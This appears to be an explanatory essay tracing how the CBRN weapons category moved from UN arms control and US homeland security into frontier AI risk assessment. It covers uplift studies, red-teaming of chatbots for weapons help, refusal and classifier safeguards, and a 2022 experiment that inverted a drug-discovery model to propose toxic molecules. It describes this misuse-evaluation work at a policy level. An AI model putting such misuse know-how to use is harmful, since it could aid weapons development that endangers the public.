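# How AI risk assessment took over the CBRN category from arms control and homeland security

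## What the four letters cover and how AI assessment uses them

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: four kinds of weapon that governments commonly regulate, plan for and try to prevent under one heading. Police and homeland security agencies often add explosives and write CBRNE. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have used the same heading for a question about their own products, namely whether a model could help someone make or use such a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists CBRN threats as one of three areas that developers increasingly agree they should assess, beside advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. (The Forum is an industry body; Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to it.)

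CBRN groups weapons that have little in common. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, while only nine states have nuclear warheads. A dirty bomb might kill nobody outside its blast, but a nuclear bomb could destroy a city. The obstacles to making these weapons also differ. Some would-be attackers cannot get the material, while others could get it but lack the skill to turn it into a weapon. This difference matters a great deal for AI risk because a chatbot can supply explanations and plans but not uranium.

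### The four kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon harms people through the toxic properties of a chemical. Under the treaty that bans such weapons, any toxic chemical counts if someone intends it for use as a weapon, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty. The possible harm varies widely. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground with the nerve agent sarin, killing 13 people and injuring over a thousand. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, by the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), records no terrorist attack on a similar scale since then. The defence analyst Al Mauroni points out in *Addressing Chemical Terrorism* that some chemical attacks fall far short of a "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD), the older diplomatic term for roughly the CBRN weapons.

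The obstacles to chemical terrorism depend on the chemical. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a study that the US Congress called for, reports that household products are easy to obtain and many toxic industrial chemicals are fairly accessible. Nerve agents and their main ingredients are extremely hard to obtain, and making them is technically very difficult. The study also finds that terrorist groups have done more harm with chemicals than with biological or radiological weapons, and easy access to some chemicals probably helps explain this. Between 1990 and 2017, it counts 47 countries with some incident of chemical terrorism, including 34 where an agent was actually used.

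*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a large study from Amazon, defines biological weapons as those that use living organisms, or toxins that organisms produce, to cause disease, death or contamination. Unlike chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, some pathogens spread from person to person, so an outbreak can grow far beyond the original release. A would-be user needs access to a dangerous organism and laboratory skills that people mostly learn by practice. AI developers seem to regard those skills as a large part of the barrier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that studies AI risk, quotes a scenario from Meta's policy in which small groups with low or moderate skill become able to carry out complex laboratory procedures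 consistently. If a model can stand in for an experienced colleague, it could plausibly help such groups.

The chemical and biological categories overlap. Toxins such as ricin are chemicals made by living things, and the OPCW treats them as both chemical and biological weapons.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material, or exposes people to it, without a nuclear explosion. The best-known type is the dirty bomb, which combines ordinary explosive with radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* says that most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and that the explosive would do more harm. The larger damage would come from fear, contamination and cleanup costs, and the NRC calls the dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption". Expertise is not much of an obstacle. According to the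 Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs*, the hardest part is acquiring the radioactive material. Hospitals, research sites and industry use radioactive sources, but the NRC says that the vast majority of licensed material in the United States would be of no use in a dirty bomb.

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, in an explosion that the NRC puts at millions of times the power of a dirty bomb. Building one requires fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a companion to the chemical study, finds that states control almost all nuclear weapons, materials and expertise. A terrorist group would need a state to help it, or a state's controls to fail. Although expertise is also restricted, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) names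 access to material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main obstacle.

The agencies that use the common label already know this. In the mid-2000s the National Academies and the US Department of Homeland Security published a series of fact sheets on terrorism, with a separate sheet for each of the four kinds of attack. *Nuclear Attack* (2005) begins by distinguishing a nuclear attack from a dirty bomb. People who work with the category can treat the four kinds separately when they need to, but AI developers mostly adopted it as a single category.

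### How an AI assessment works

Developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which severe risks a company assesses, at what point it will act, and what safeguards it will use. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their time.) The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, and METR counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says the number more than doubled that year.

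These frameworks leave out most of what can go wrong with AI. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that qualify a risk for inclusion: the model adds danger beyond that of existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. A pandemic pathogen easily fits this description, but a dirty bomb fits it less well, at least if the American regulator is right that casualties would be limited.

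An assessment starts from a threat model, an account of who might misuse the system, why, and through what steps. From this the developer derives a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, rates a model as "high" risk if, among other things, it meaningfully helps a person with a general scientific education develop and deliver a known CBRN threat. This criterion doesn't specify a kind of weapon, so the same wording covers both a nerve agent and an atomic bomb.

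The developer then tests the model, mainly to measure uplift. Gupta and colleagues define this as the increase in what a non-expert can plan or carry out because of the model, relative to public tools alone. A model that recites dangerous facts gives no uplift if a search engine supplies the same facts just as well. Measured uplift therefore depends heavily on the comparison, and developers choose different ones. OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, whereas the Amazon study gave its comparison group a present-day internet search. The Frontier Model Forum describes the trade-off between fixed and moving baselines. If the baseline is fixed, a cautious company may hold back while less careful rivals carry on. If it moves, each model adds only a little to the last, and the total risk can rise gradually without any single release looking alarming.

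Much of the testing is red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful output from a model to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming works well for showing that a model can give a dangerous answer, but it does not show how much the model would help a typical non-expert. Gupta and colleagues argue that measuring this requires a controlled comparison between people with the model and people without it.

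If a model crosses the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a classifier, an automated system that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. It can also guard the model's files more closely against theft. Most frameworks also provide for withholding a model if the safeguards are not good enough. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. The company says in advance what it will do if a capability appears, so that it does not have to decide later under commercial pressure.

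### One assessment from start to finish

The Amazon study is a useful example because it covers all four letters and follows the whole sequence. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people without specialist expertise and assigned each to one of the four kinds of weapon. The participants wrote plans for fictional scenarios, some with only internet search and some with a model that Amazon had not yet released more broadly. Another group planned without the model on one day and revised with its help the next. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model's help.

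The team defined "material" uplift in advance. The model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring range on at least one measure of plan quality, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

The chemical plans showed no material uplift under the rule, even though reviewers rated the quality of instruction expert-level in 69 percent of the model-assisted chemical work. That share was about the same as for radiological work (68 percent) and far above nuclear (26 percent) and biological (19 percent). Expert-sounding instruction was common and did not by itself distinguish the people who had the model from the people who had a search engine.

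Amazon then updated its content moderation and added training data aimed at the weaknesses the study had found. The authors report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the test was repeated. The radiological finding therefore describes a version from before these changes, not the one available to the public.

The pattern isn't a sound basis for ranking the four dangers, because nobody carried out any of the plans, the scores rest on experts' estimates of what would have worked, and the company was judging a model with its own method. More importantly, the nuclear scenario involved obtaining and smuggling nuclear material, not building a bomb, so a null result there tells us little about weapon design. The researchers also had to define "non-expert" differently across domains. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological groups needed at least one relevant college-level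 course, while the nuclear group had no minimum. Although the paper has "CBRN" in its title, they conclude that developers must evaluate each domain independently.

### Who carries out the work

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write the frameworks, run many of the tests and decide whether to release a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the American government's main contact with these companies for testing their models. Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, researches and tests advanced models for the British government.

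The other two bodies are the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories. The NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and for preventing their spread. The national laboratories are the department's research laboratories, some of which, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design and maintain the American arsenal. These bodies matter to AI companies because they have access to sensitive or classified information. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies without that access find it hard to design good tests or to say what would count as a dangerous result.

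These bodies do not all cover the same threats when they assess weapons risk. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025, six named CBRN as a whole: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. OpenAI and Meta covered biological and chemical threats, and Magic and G42 only biological ones. Companies can evidently leave radiological and nuclear threats out of a framework, yet half of these twelve included them.

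This raises three questions. Where did the category come from, given that the United Nations had already grouped roughly these weapons together in 1948? Why did so many developers and governments keep all four letters, when a lack of knowledge seems to be a smaller obstacle for two of them? And how did the single label change the thresholds companies wrote, the tests they ran and the help they sought from the national laboratories?

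## How four kinds of weapon became one category, 1945 to the 2000s

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. An essay on the term's history, *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon* (2025), traces it to a speech by the Archbishop of Canterbury, William Cosmo Gordon Lang, in December 1937. The essay interprets the phrase as a reference to the air raids on cities in Spain and China, which would mean Lang was talking about ordinary explosives. After the Second World War, diplomats applied the phrase to atomic, biological and chemical weapons. They settled its meaning while dividing work between two United Nations commissions, which explains much of what the category contains.

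### Two commissions and a list

On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada issued a joint declaration on atomic energy. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission to propose ways to rid national arsenals of atomic weapons and of "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American military research during the war, did much of the drafting. He added the other weapons with biological warfare in mind, because he saw it as a coming danger that would need international control, much as the bomb did. The American biological weapons programme was still secret, which may be why the declaration names no weapon besides the atomic one.

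The General Assembly used almost the same words in January 1946, when it created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In February 1947 the Security Council set up the Commission for Conventional Armaments and told it not to deal with anything that belonged to the atomic commission. That clearly included atomic bombs, but nobody had defined the "other" weapons, so the conventional commission could not tell whether it was responsible for poison gas, for example.

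The American government badly wanted to keep the two commissions apart. The Soviet Union kept trying to link atomic weapons to general disarmament, and American officials thought this would delay atomic control and confuse the debate. The State Department's *General Disarmament Including Atomic Weapons*, a position paper from 1947, gives six reasons for separate commissions. The reasons were that atomic energy was unique, that it was more urgent, more important and more complex than conventional arms, that a separate commission would keep the issues clear, and that the goals differed, because governments wanted to "eliminate" atomic weapons but only to "regulate" and "reduce" conventional ones.

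All six reasons are about atomic energy. The paper argues, for instance, that the nature of nuclear fission called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the raw material. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a culture of bacteria or a tank of chlorine, and the paper doesn't discuss either. Biological and chemical weapons were grouped with atomic weapons because of a phrase in the 1945 declaration, although nobody had shown that the same controls would suit them.

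The conventional commission considered defining the category by harm. Time magazine reported that an American adviser, Franklin Lindsay, proposed including any invention that could destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. Delegates might have hesitated because this scale was imprecise, since an earthquake can kill ten people or a hundred thousand. Someone would also have had to estimate the harm each weapon could do before anyone knew which commission should discuss it.

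The definition that the commission adopted in August 1948 is mostly a list: atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It mentions harm only in a final clause about future weapons, which would count if their effects were "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons on the list. The listed weapons didn't have to pass this comparison. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and it doesn't rank the four kinds or claim that they are equally dangerous. The commission didn't need it to, because delegates only had to know which weapons were another body's responsibility.

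Radioactive material was on the 1948 list because military planners thought a state might scatter it to make ground or cities unusable. The US Army tested weapons of this sort in Utah between 1949 and 1952 but then lost interest, and no state ever used them in war. Today the usual example of a radiological weapon is a terrorist's dirty bomb.

In 1952 the United Nations replaced both commissions with a single Disarmament Commission. The definition no longer marked a boundary between commissions, but governments kept using it.

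### One phrase and separate treaties

In the 1970s the Soviet Union proposed a ban on new types of weapons of mass destruction, which raised the question of which weapons the term already covered. In December 1977 the General Assembly affirmed the 1948 definition. By then the phrase was also part of treaty law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from placing nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit, and a 1971 treaty applies a similar rule to the seabed.

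Those agreements restrict where a state may put its weapons. When governments tried to restrict the weapons themselves, they dealt with one kind at a time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and committed the other members to do without them, with international inspectors checking their nuclear material. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, ban those weapons outright, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. Each arrangement reflects what the weapon is made of and how easily an outsider can check. Inspectors can count and seal uranium, for example, but a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines may look much like one that grows them for war.

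Arms controllers had put radiological weapons on their founding list, but no disarmament treaty ever covered them. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1979, but the talks stalled, partly because some countries also wanted to ban attacks on nuclear power stations. A 2005 convention requires states to make it a crime for individuals to use radioactive material as a weapon, but it doesn't require any government to disarm. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) orders all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, but it omits radiological ones.

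In ordinary use, the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" was narrower still. Until about 1991 it almost always meant nuclear weapons, according to the security scholar Christian Enemark's *Farewell to WMD* (2011). This changed with the Gulf War that year. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and it also had biological and nuclear programmes. Officials and journalists needed one term for all of these, and the phrase came into wide public use as a description of Iraq's weapons programmes.

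### What counter-terrorism did to the definition

American lawmakers took a term that diplomats had used to specify which weapons a negotiation covered, and used it to define a crime that prosecutors could charge. In September 1994, a year and a half after terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York, Congress passed a large crime bill that made it a federal offence to use a weapon of mass destruction. The bill's definition includes poison gas, disease organisms and dangerous releases of radiation. It also includes any "destructive device", a term that federal firearms law applies to bombs, grenades, mines and small rockets, so even a hand grenade is a weapon of mass destruction under this law.

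US prosecutors have used the law on weapons of mass destruction mainly in cases involving conventional explosives, which it added to the definition. In 1997 a federal jury convicted Timothy McVeigh of using a weapon of mass destruction, a truckload of fertiliser and fuel that blew up a government building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. In 2013 the government brought the same charge over the pressure-cooker bombs that killed three people at the Boston Marathon. Siemon Wezeman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told the news agency IPS that people saw this usage as "weird", because most of them took the term to mean weapons that kill on a very large scale. He added that American official terminology seemed to contain some 50 definitions (*U.S. Accused of Politicising Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2013).

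Congress had supplied more than one definition of a weapon of mass destruction. In 1996, a year after the sarin attack in Tokyo, it passed the Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, which paid to train police, fire and medical services in 120 cities. The act's definition leaves out explosives and covers only weapons intended or able to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people". A pipe bomb still counted as a weapon of mass destruction in federal court, but not under the training programme.

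The Pentagon also revised its military definition of weapons of mass destruction, widening it in 1998 so that high explosives could count. In 2009 it removed them and limited the term to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons capable of "a high order of destruction" or of mass casualties. This made the scale of harm a condition, which the UN's 1948 definition never did for the weapons it listed. Read literally, the UN definition covers a small vial of nerve agent, but the Pentagon's may not.

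There was a practical case for adding explosives to CBRN to make CBRNE. A fire crew that arrives at an explosion has to find out whether the smoke contains anything worse, and much of the work that follows (cordons, protective suits, decontamination, hospital beds) is the same either way. CBRNE is therefore a sensible heading for people who plan that work. Cahill's *The Vocabulary of Terror*, a guide to the jargon by a former emergency planner, attributes the label's popularity simply to its covering all of these threats. Responders can group hazards by what to do in the first hour without judging how hard each weapon is to make.

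### From NBC to CBRN

Cold War soldiers spoke of ABC weapons (atomic, biological and chemical) and later of NBC weapons, with "nuclear" replacing "atomic". Neither label had a separate letter for radiological weapons, because armies expected to meet radiation as fallout from a nuclear explosion. Cahill notes that American civil defence in the 1950s and 1960s prepared mostly for a nuclear attack by another state, and he connects the later interest in dirty bombs with the rise of terrorists without state backing.

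Two episodes show how concern about radiological weapons grew. In 1995 Chechen separatists directed a Russian television crew to a package of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park. Nobody had detonated it, and it seems to have served as a threat. In June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September, the US Attorney General announced the arrest of José Padilla, an American he accused of planning to set off a dirty bomb. Prosecutors never charged Padilla with that plot, though a court later convicted him of other terrorism offences. By then the possibility of a dirty bomb attack had become a standard part of American planning. Radiological weapons now needed their own letter in the acronym because a group that could not build a nuclear bomb might still steal a radiation source from a hospital.

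CBRN replaced NBC because planners had started to think about a different sort of attacker. They added the R for radiological weapons, which a small group might manage. The abbreviation does not distinguish these from nuclear weapons, which were nearly out of such a group's reach.

Institutions quickly formed around the label. The National Guard began setting up Weapons of Mass Destruction Civil Support Teams in the late 1990s, and the FBI opened a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate in 2006. The Joint Staff, which advises the American military leadership, had an office to set requirements for CBRN defence. In 2004, under Project BioShield, Congress made $5.6 billion available over ten years for drugs and vaccines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents. Most purchases were for biological threats such as anthrax and smallpox, because vaccines and antibiotics could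 do the most good against them. Officials evidently still made separate decisions for each kind of weapon within the shared budget.

The Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003, at first handled some of these threats separately. Its Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, founded in 2005, looked for smuggled nuclear and radioactive material and spent several hundred million dollars a year, while other offices handled germs and chemicals. In 2017 the department merged the nuclear office with much of its health office to form a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. Once such an office exists, with its own budget, its staff and contractors have a reason to keep treating the four kinds of weapon as one subject.

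People who used the same terms did not always mean the same things by them. In *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, Franklin observes that American agencies use WMD, CBRN and CBRNE practically as synonyms, although each term implies different policies. He warns that this can hamper coordination between agencies and mislead the public about what an attacker or a responder could do. NATO had similar trouble within the single label CBRN. For *Review of CBRN Medical and Operational Terminologies in NATO CBRN Publications*, Kelley and Curling (2016) compared 12 of the alliance's documents and found that more than 80 percent of the terms and definitions had not gone through NATO's own standardisation process. This figure reflects missing paperwork as much as real disagreement, since a term can lack official approval and still mean the same thing to everyone. But the approval process was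 meant to make communication clear, and medical staff from several countries might have to work from these documents together.

### Carus's count

In January 2005 the US Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, made one military command responsible for coordinating the Pentagon's work against weapons of mass destruction. Somebody then had to decide what the command was responsible for. W. Seth Carus, a specialist in biological weapons at the National Defense University in Washington, set out to answer this question by collecting the definitions in use. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)*, identified more than 40 with some official or semi-official standing. He sorted them into six groups, according to what each includes:

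- nuclear, biological and chemical weapons;
- those weapons plus radiological ones, which is the CBRN list;
- the CBRN list plus high explosives;
- CBRN weapons, but only if they can cause mass destruction or mass casualties;
- any weapon that can cause mass destruction or mass casualties, whether or not it is on the CBRN list;
- weapons of mass destruction "or effect", which can extend to cyberattacks and other means of massive disruption.

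These groups mix two ways of defining the term. Some definitions go by what a weapon is made of, so any amount of sarin counts. Others go by what a weapon does, which makes the amount matter and may make the material irrelevant. A definition by material is easy to apply, because a laboratory can tell whether a substance is sarin, but it counts even an attack that hurts nobody. A definition by effect is closer to the plain meaning of "mass destruction", but it requires choosing a number of deaths and predicting whether a weapon would cause that many. The fourth group combines the two tests and has the problems of both.

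Carus also estimates that these weapons caused about 0.1 percent of the deaths in twentieth-century wars. The figure can only be rough, because estimates for Hiroshima and Nagasaki run from about 110,000 dead to more than 200,000, and totals for the century's wars differ by tens of millions. Still, the share is well below one percent on any of the usual numbers, and rifles, artillery and ordinary bombs did nearly all of the killing. If past deaths were the test, the category would include those weapons long before biological or radiological ones.

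The low figure is weaker evidence about the future. It is low largely because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a single exchange between nuclear powers could raise it sharply within hours. No comparable event seems possible with chemical or radiological weapons. A single average for the whole category therefore understates the nuclear danger and is of little use in judging the others.

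### The case against grouping

Arms control staff at the Pentagon were among the early objectors to the term. In the early 1990s they tried unsuccessfully to discourage its use, as one of them recalls in *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon*. They thought nuclear weapons were so much more destructive than the rest that a common label was an analytical mistake and would produce bad policy.

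Wolfgang Panofsky makes the fullest version of this argument in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998). Panofsky, a physicist, had directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center and sat on the board of the Arms Control Association. He compares nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, leaving out radiological ones, and finds that they differ in nearly every respect that matters to a government.

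Panofsky first compares the weapons' destructive power. A nuclear warhead can carry up to a million times the explosive power of an ordinary one of similar size, and its effects are predictable. Weight for weight, a biological weapon might in theory kill as many people, but only if the attacker spreads the agent over a wide area in favorable weather, and nobody has real experience of doing this in war. Chemical weapons are many orders of magnitude less destructive than either. He thinks including them in the category is misleading and suggests "weapons of terror" as a better name.

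Defences also work better against some of these weapons than others. Panofsky recalls that British air defences in the Second World War shot down about one attacking aircraft in ten. After ten raids, only about a third of the German force was left, and London was badly damaged but still standing. The same success rate would be useless against nuclear weapons, because one large warhead that got through would destroy most of the city. By contrast, masks and protective clothing work quite well against chemicals and germs, and vaccines can help if the defender knows which germ to expect.

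Panofsky then turns to terrorists. Like the National Academies in 2024, he thought that a group could hardly build a nuclear bomb without a state's help, which makes controls on weapons and fissile material the main protection. The science behind chemical and biological weapons was already widely known in 1998, and most of the ingredients have legitimate uses, so he expected prevention to depend on intelligence and police work. Because nuclear weapons are the greater danger in the hands of states, while a small group is more likely to use chemical or biological weapons, a single label for all of them obscures which attacker a policy is meant to address.

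Panofsky worried mainly about nuclear strategy. Because the United States had given up chemical and biological weapons, it could not threaten to respond in kind to an attack with them, and some officials hinted at a nuclear response. Grouping nerve gas with hydrogen bombs can make such a threat sound proportionate. Panofsky believed that the threat would raise the prestige of chemical and biological weapons, turning them into a "poor man's" nuclear arsenal, and weaken Washington's promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none. Five years later, Bremer Mærli (2003) argued in *The Real Weapon of Mass Destruction* that the United States had in effect abandoned this promise through its policy of answering chemical and biological attacks with nuclear weapons.

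Panofsky had written that some uses of nuclear weapons remained legal for the five recognised nuclear powers. *The 1996 ICJ Opinion and the Legality of Nuclear Weapons* (1998), a letter to the editor in Arms Control Today, replied that the International Court of Justice had found their use generally illegal and had left open only the extreme case in which a state's survival was at stake. The correction is fair on use, but the treaties still treated possession very differently from one kind of weapon to another, which was enough for Panofsky's purpose. That difference remains even though a treaty has banned nuclear weapons for its members since 2021, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

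The critics' best example was Iraq. By 1998, Panofsky reports, international inspectors had concluded that the country's nuclear programme was no longer active, but they could not account for all of its chemical and biological work. President Clinton and his officials nevertheless spoke of Iraq's "weapons of mass destruction" without saying which ones they meant. The American and British governments used the same phrase in the months before they invaded in 2003. The phrase could mean anything from old mustard gas shells to an atomic bomb, and the case for war depends heavily on which. The invading forces found no stockpiles of any of these weapons.

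By the early 2000s, doubts about the term "weapons of mass destruction" were widespread. In February 2003 Jonathan Tucker, an authority on biological warfare, told Voice of America that it fits nuclear weapons, and biological weapons under some conditions, but not chemical weapons, which he considered battlefield weapons. Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence on Iraq, published in July 2004, expressed some sympathy with the view that people now used the term in so many ways that it confused readers more than it helped them. In *The End of “WMD”*, the nuclear policy analyst Joseph Cirincione (2005) announced that he and his co-authors were dropping the term from the new edition of their reference book on the spread of these weapons. He blamed it for justifying policies that more precise language would not have supported.

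Mauroni, the defence analyst, complained in a passage reproduced in *Rethinking Chem-Bio Capabilities* (2009) that analysts treat any use of a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, however small, as a case of mass destruction. He expected terrorist attempts to remain single attacks with few casualties, and he pointed to Iraqi insurgents who had put chlorine tanks into vehicle bombs to little effect. Panofsky feared that the label would distract governments from nuclear war, while Mauroni thought it led them to prepare for a catastrophe when a local emergency was likelier.

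The critics agreed that the category was too broad but disagreed about what it should include. Bremer Mærli would have kept only nuclear weapons, while Tucker would also have kept some biological ones. None of the critics made much effort to defend including radiological weapons. A narrower official definition would therefore have needed a new agreement on how much harm counts as "mass", a question the 1948 commission had avoided.

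### Carus's defence of the term

Carus knew these objections and still recommended keeping the term, with a meaning close to the 1948 one. His reason was legal: the United States has signed treaties that forbid it to put weapons of mass destruction in certain places, and it needs an agreed definition to know what it has promised. The 1948 definition, which the General Assembly affirmed in 1977, provides one. The phrase would remain in the treaties even if American officials stopped using it, and stretching it to include grenades would make it mean one thing in criminal law and another in international obligations.

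Carus's argument works well against the claim that the term has no settled meaning. The term has one in arms control, and most of the confusion he documents comes from domestic laws and military manuals that departed from it. But his argument doesn't really address Panofsky's point. A state can know which weapons it may not put in orbit and still make the mistake of planning for all of them in the same way. The treaties are evidence for Panofsky, since governments used the collective term in those on outer space and the seabed but wrote separate rules when they wanted to control the weapons directly.

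Many specialists dealt with the problem by saying CBRN instead. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* prefers the older term but grants that CBRN has a clear advantage, because a weapon that harms people with a chemical agent is a chemical weapon however many it kills. The essay objects to including radiological weapons, which it says pose little risk of immediate harm. The word "mass" at least provides a test for whether a weapon belongs in the category, and a dirty bomb might well fail it. CBRN, which AI companies adopted after 2022, is a precise list of four kinds of weapon with no stated reason for grouping them.

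## How the category entered AI assessment, 2022 to 2024

Before chatbots became popular, researchers studying AI and weapons could focus on one kind of weapon. The best-known experiment, published in March 2022, was about chemicals. A small American drug company ran it for a conference held by the Swiss federal institute for nuclear, biological and chemical protection. Its researchers reversed the scoring in a program that searched for safe medicines, so that it favoured toxic molecules. According to a 2024 review of AI regulation by Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, the program produced 40,000 of them in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of the new molecules, so the experiment showed only what a program could propose.

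A program that designs molecules doesn't need to be tested for nuclear risks, but a chatbot will attempt an answer on almost any subject, so its developer has to choose which dangerous subjects to test. Arms control and homeland security already had a list of such subjects in the CBRN category, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

### OpenAI's four domains

OpenAI finished training its GPT-4 model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to look for dangers in it. It published the results in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report released with the model in March 2023. Testers checked whether GPT-4 could give useful information to people who wanted "nuclear, radiological, biological, and chemical weapons". The heading of the weapons section refers to "unconventional weapons", and the section doesn't use the abbreviation CBRN. A footnote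 adopts NATO's definition of the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, which covers the same four kinds.

This footnote is the clearest borrowing in the early documents because OpenAI names its source. NATO's definition includes a reservation about states' rights and obligations under three treaties, one each for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Gaulkin (2023) remarked in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that this might be the first time anyone had cited the definition in announcing a Silicon Valley product.

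The published findings cover the four domains unevenly. Testers reported that the model could name the basic components of a dirty bomb, rework some harmful biochemical compounds and identify mutations that affect how dangerous a pathogen is. They reported nothing specific to building a nuclear weapon, but this omission is weak evidence about what they found, because OpenAI deliberately gave few details. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher whom the report credits with the nonproliferation testing, wrote on Twitter that the company wanted to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors.

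OpenAI tested all four domains, although its system card describes information as only one of several "ingredients" of a successful weapons effort. The card adds that export controls and licences often make the materials and equipment hard to get.

### Three letters at the White House, four at Anthropic

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary promises to the American government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the risks they agreed to examine when red-teaming new models. The first item is "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", and the list does not mention nuclear weapons.

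The document doesn't explain why it leaves out nuclear risks, whereas the old military label NBC left out radiological ones. Officials may have thought a nuclear bomb too far out of an ordinary user's reach to be worth listing, or they may not have thought much about the list. The introduction mentions "biological, cybersecurity, and societal risks", and the promise to red-team gives "bio, cyber, and other safety areas" as examples. Biology is the only part of CBRN named in both places, so the drafters seem to have had mainly biology in mind.

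Anthropic used the full abbreviation two months later in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which gave "CBRN" and cyber threats as examples of how people might misuse AI to cause large-scale harm. In a footnote, Anthropic spelled out the four letters and acknowledged that some of these domains "will become more or less relevant for evaluation over time". The policy refers several times to the White House commitments, but those can't have been the source of all four letters because they left one out.

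Anthropic's work was narrower than the CBRN label. The company said it would evaluate bioweapons risks first, in consultation with unnamed "world-class biosecurity experts", and expected to work with specialists in the rest of CBRN "in the near future". It also drew on biology for the policy's AI Safety Levels, which it uses to classify models and based loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms.

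### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that included the first definition of a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term covers large general-purpose models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for people without expertise to create, obtain or use "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear (CBRN) weapons", carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The Frontier Model Forum later found developers converging on roughly the same three areas.

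The definition includes all four CBRN categories, but some of the tasks based on it cover fewer. The order directed the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could produce "nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical" and certain infrastructure threats. This list doesn't name radiological weapons, though the department could have counted them under nonproliferation. Companies building the largest models had to report their red-teaming results to the government. Until official testing guidance existed, biological weapons were the only weapons those reports had to cover.

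The order's reporting rule for large models also singled out biology. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. The order set no special threshold for models trained on chemistry or nuclear physics.

The order's section on "CBRN threats" has "a particular focus on biological weapons". It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its other tasks concern biology: a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, and measures to screen purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, which a customer could use to build a pathogen.

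Like the diplomats before them, the order's drafters could name all four types of weapon in a definition without committing anyone to work on them. The work they did assign was mostly on biology.

### OpenAI's framework and the agency documents of 2024

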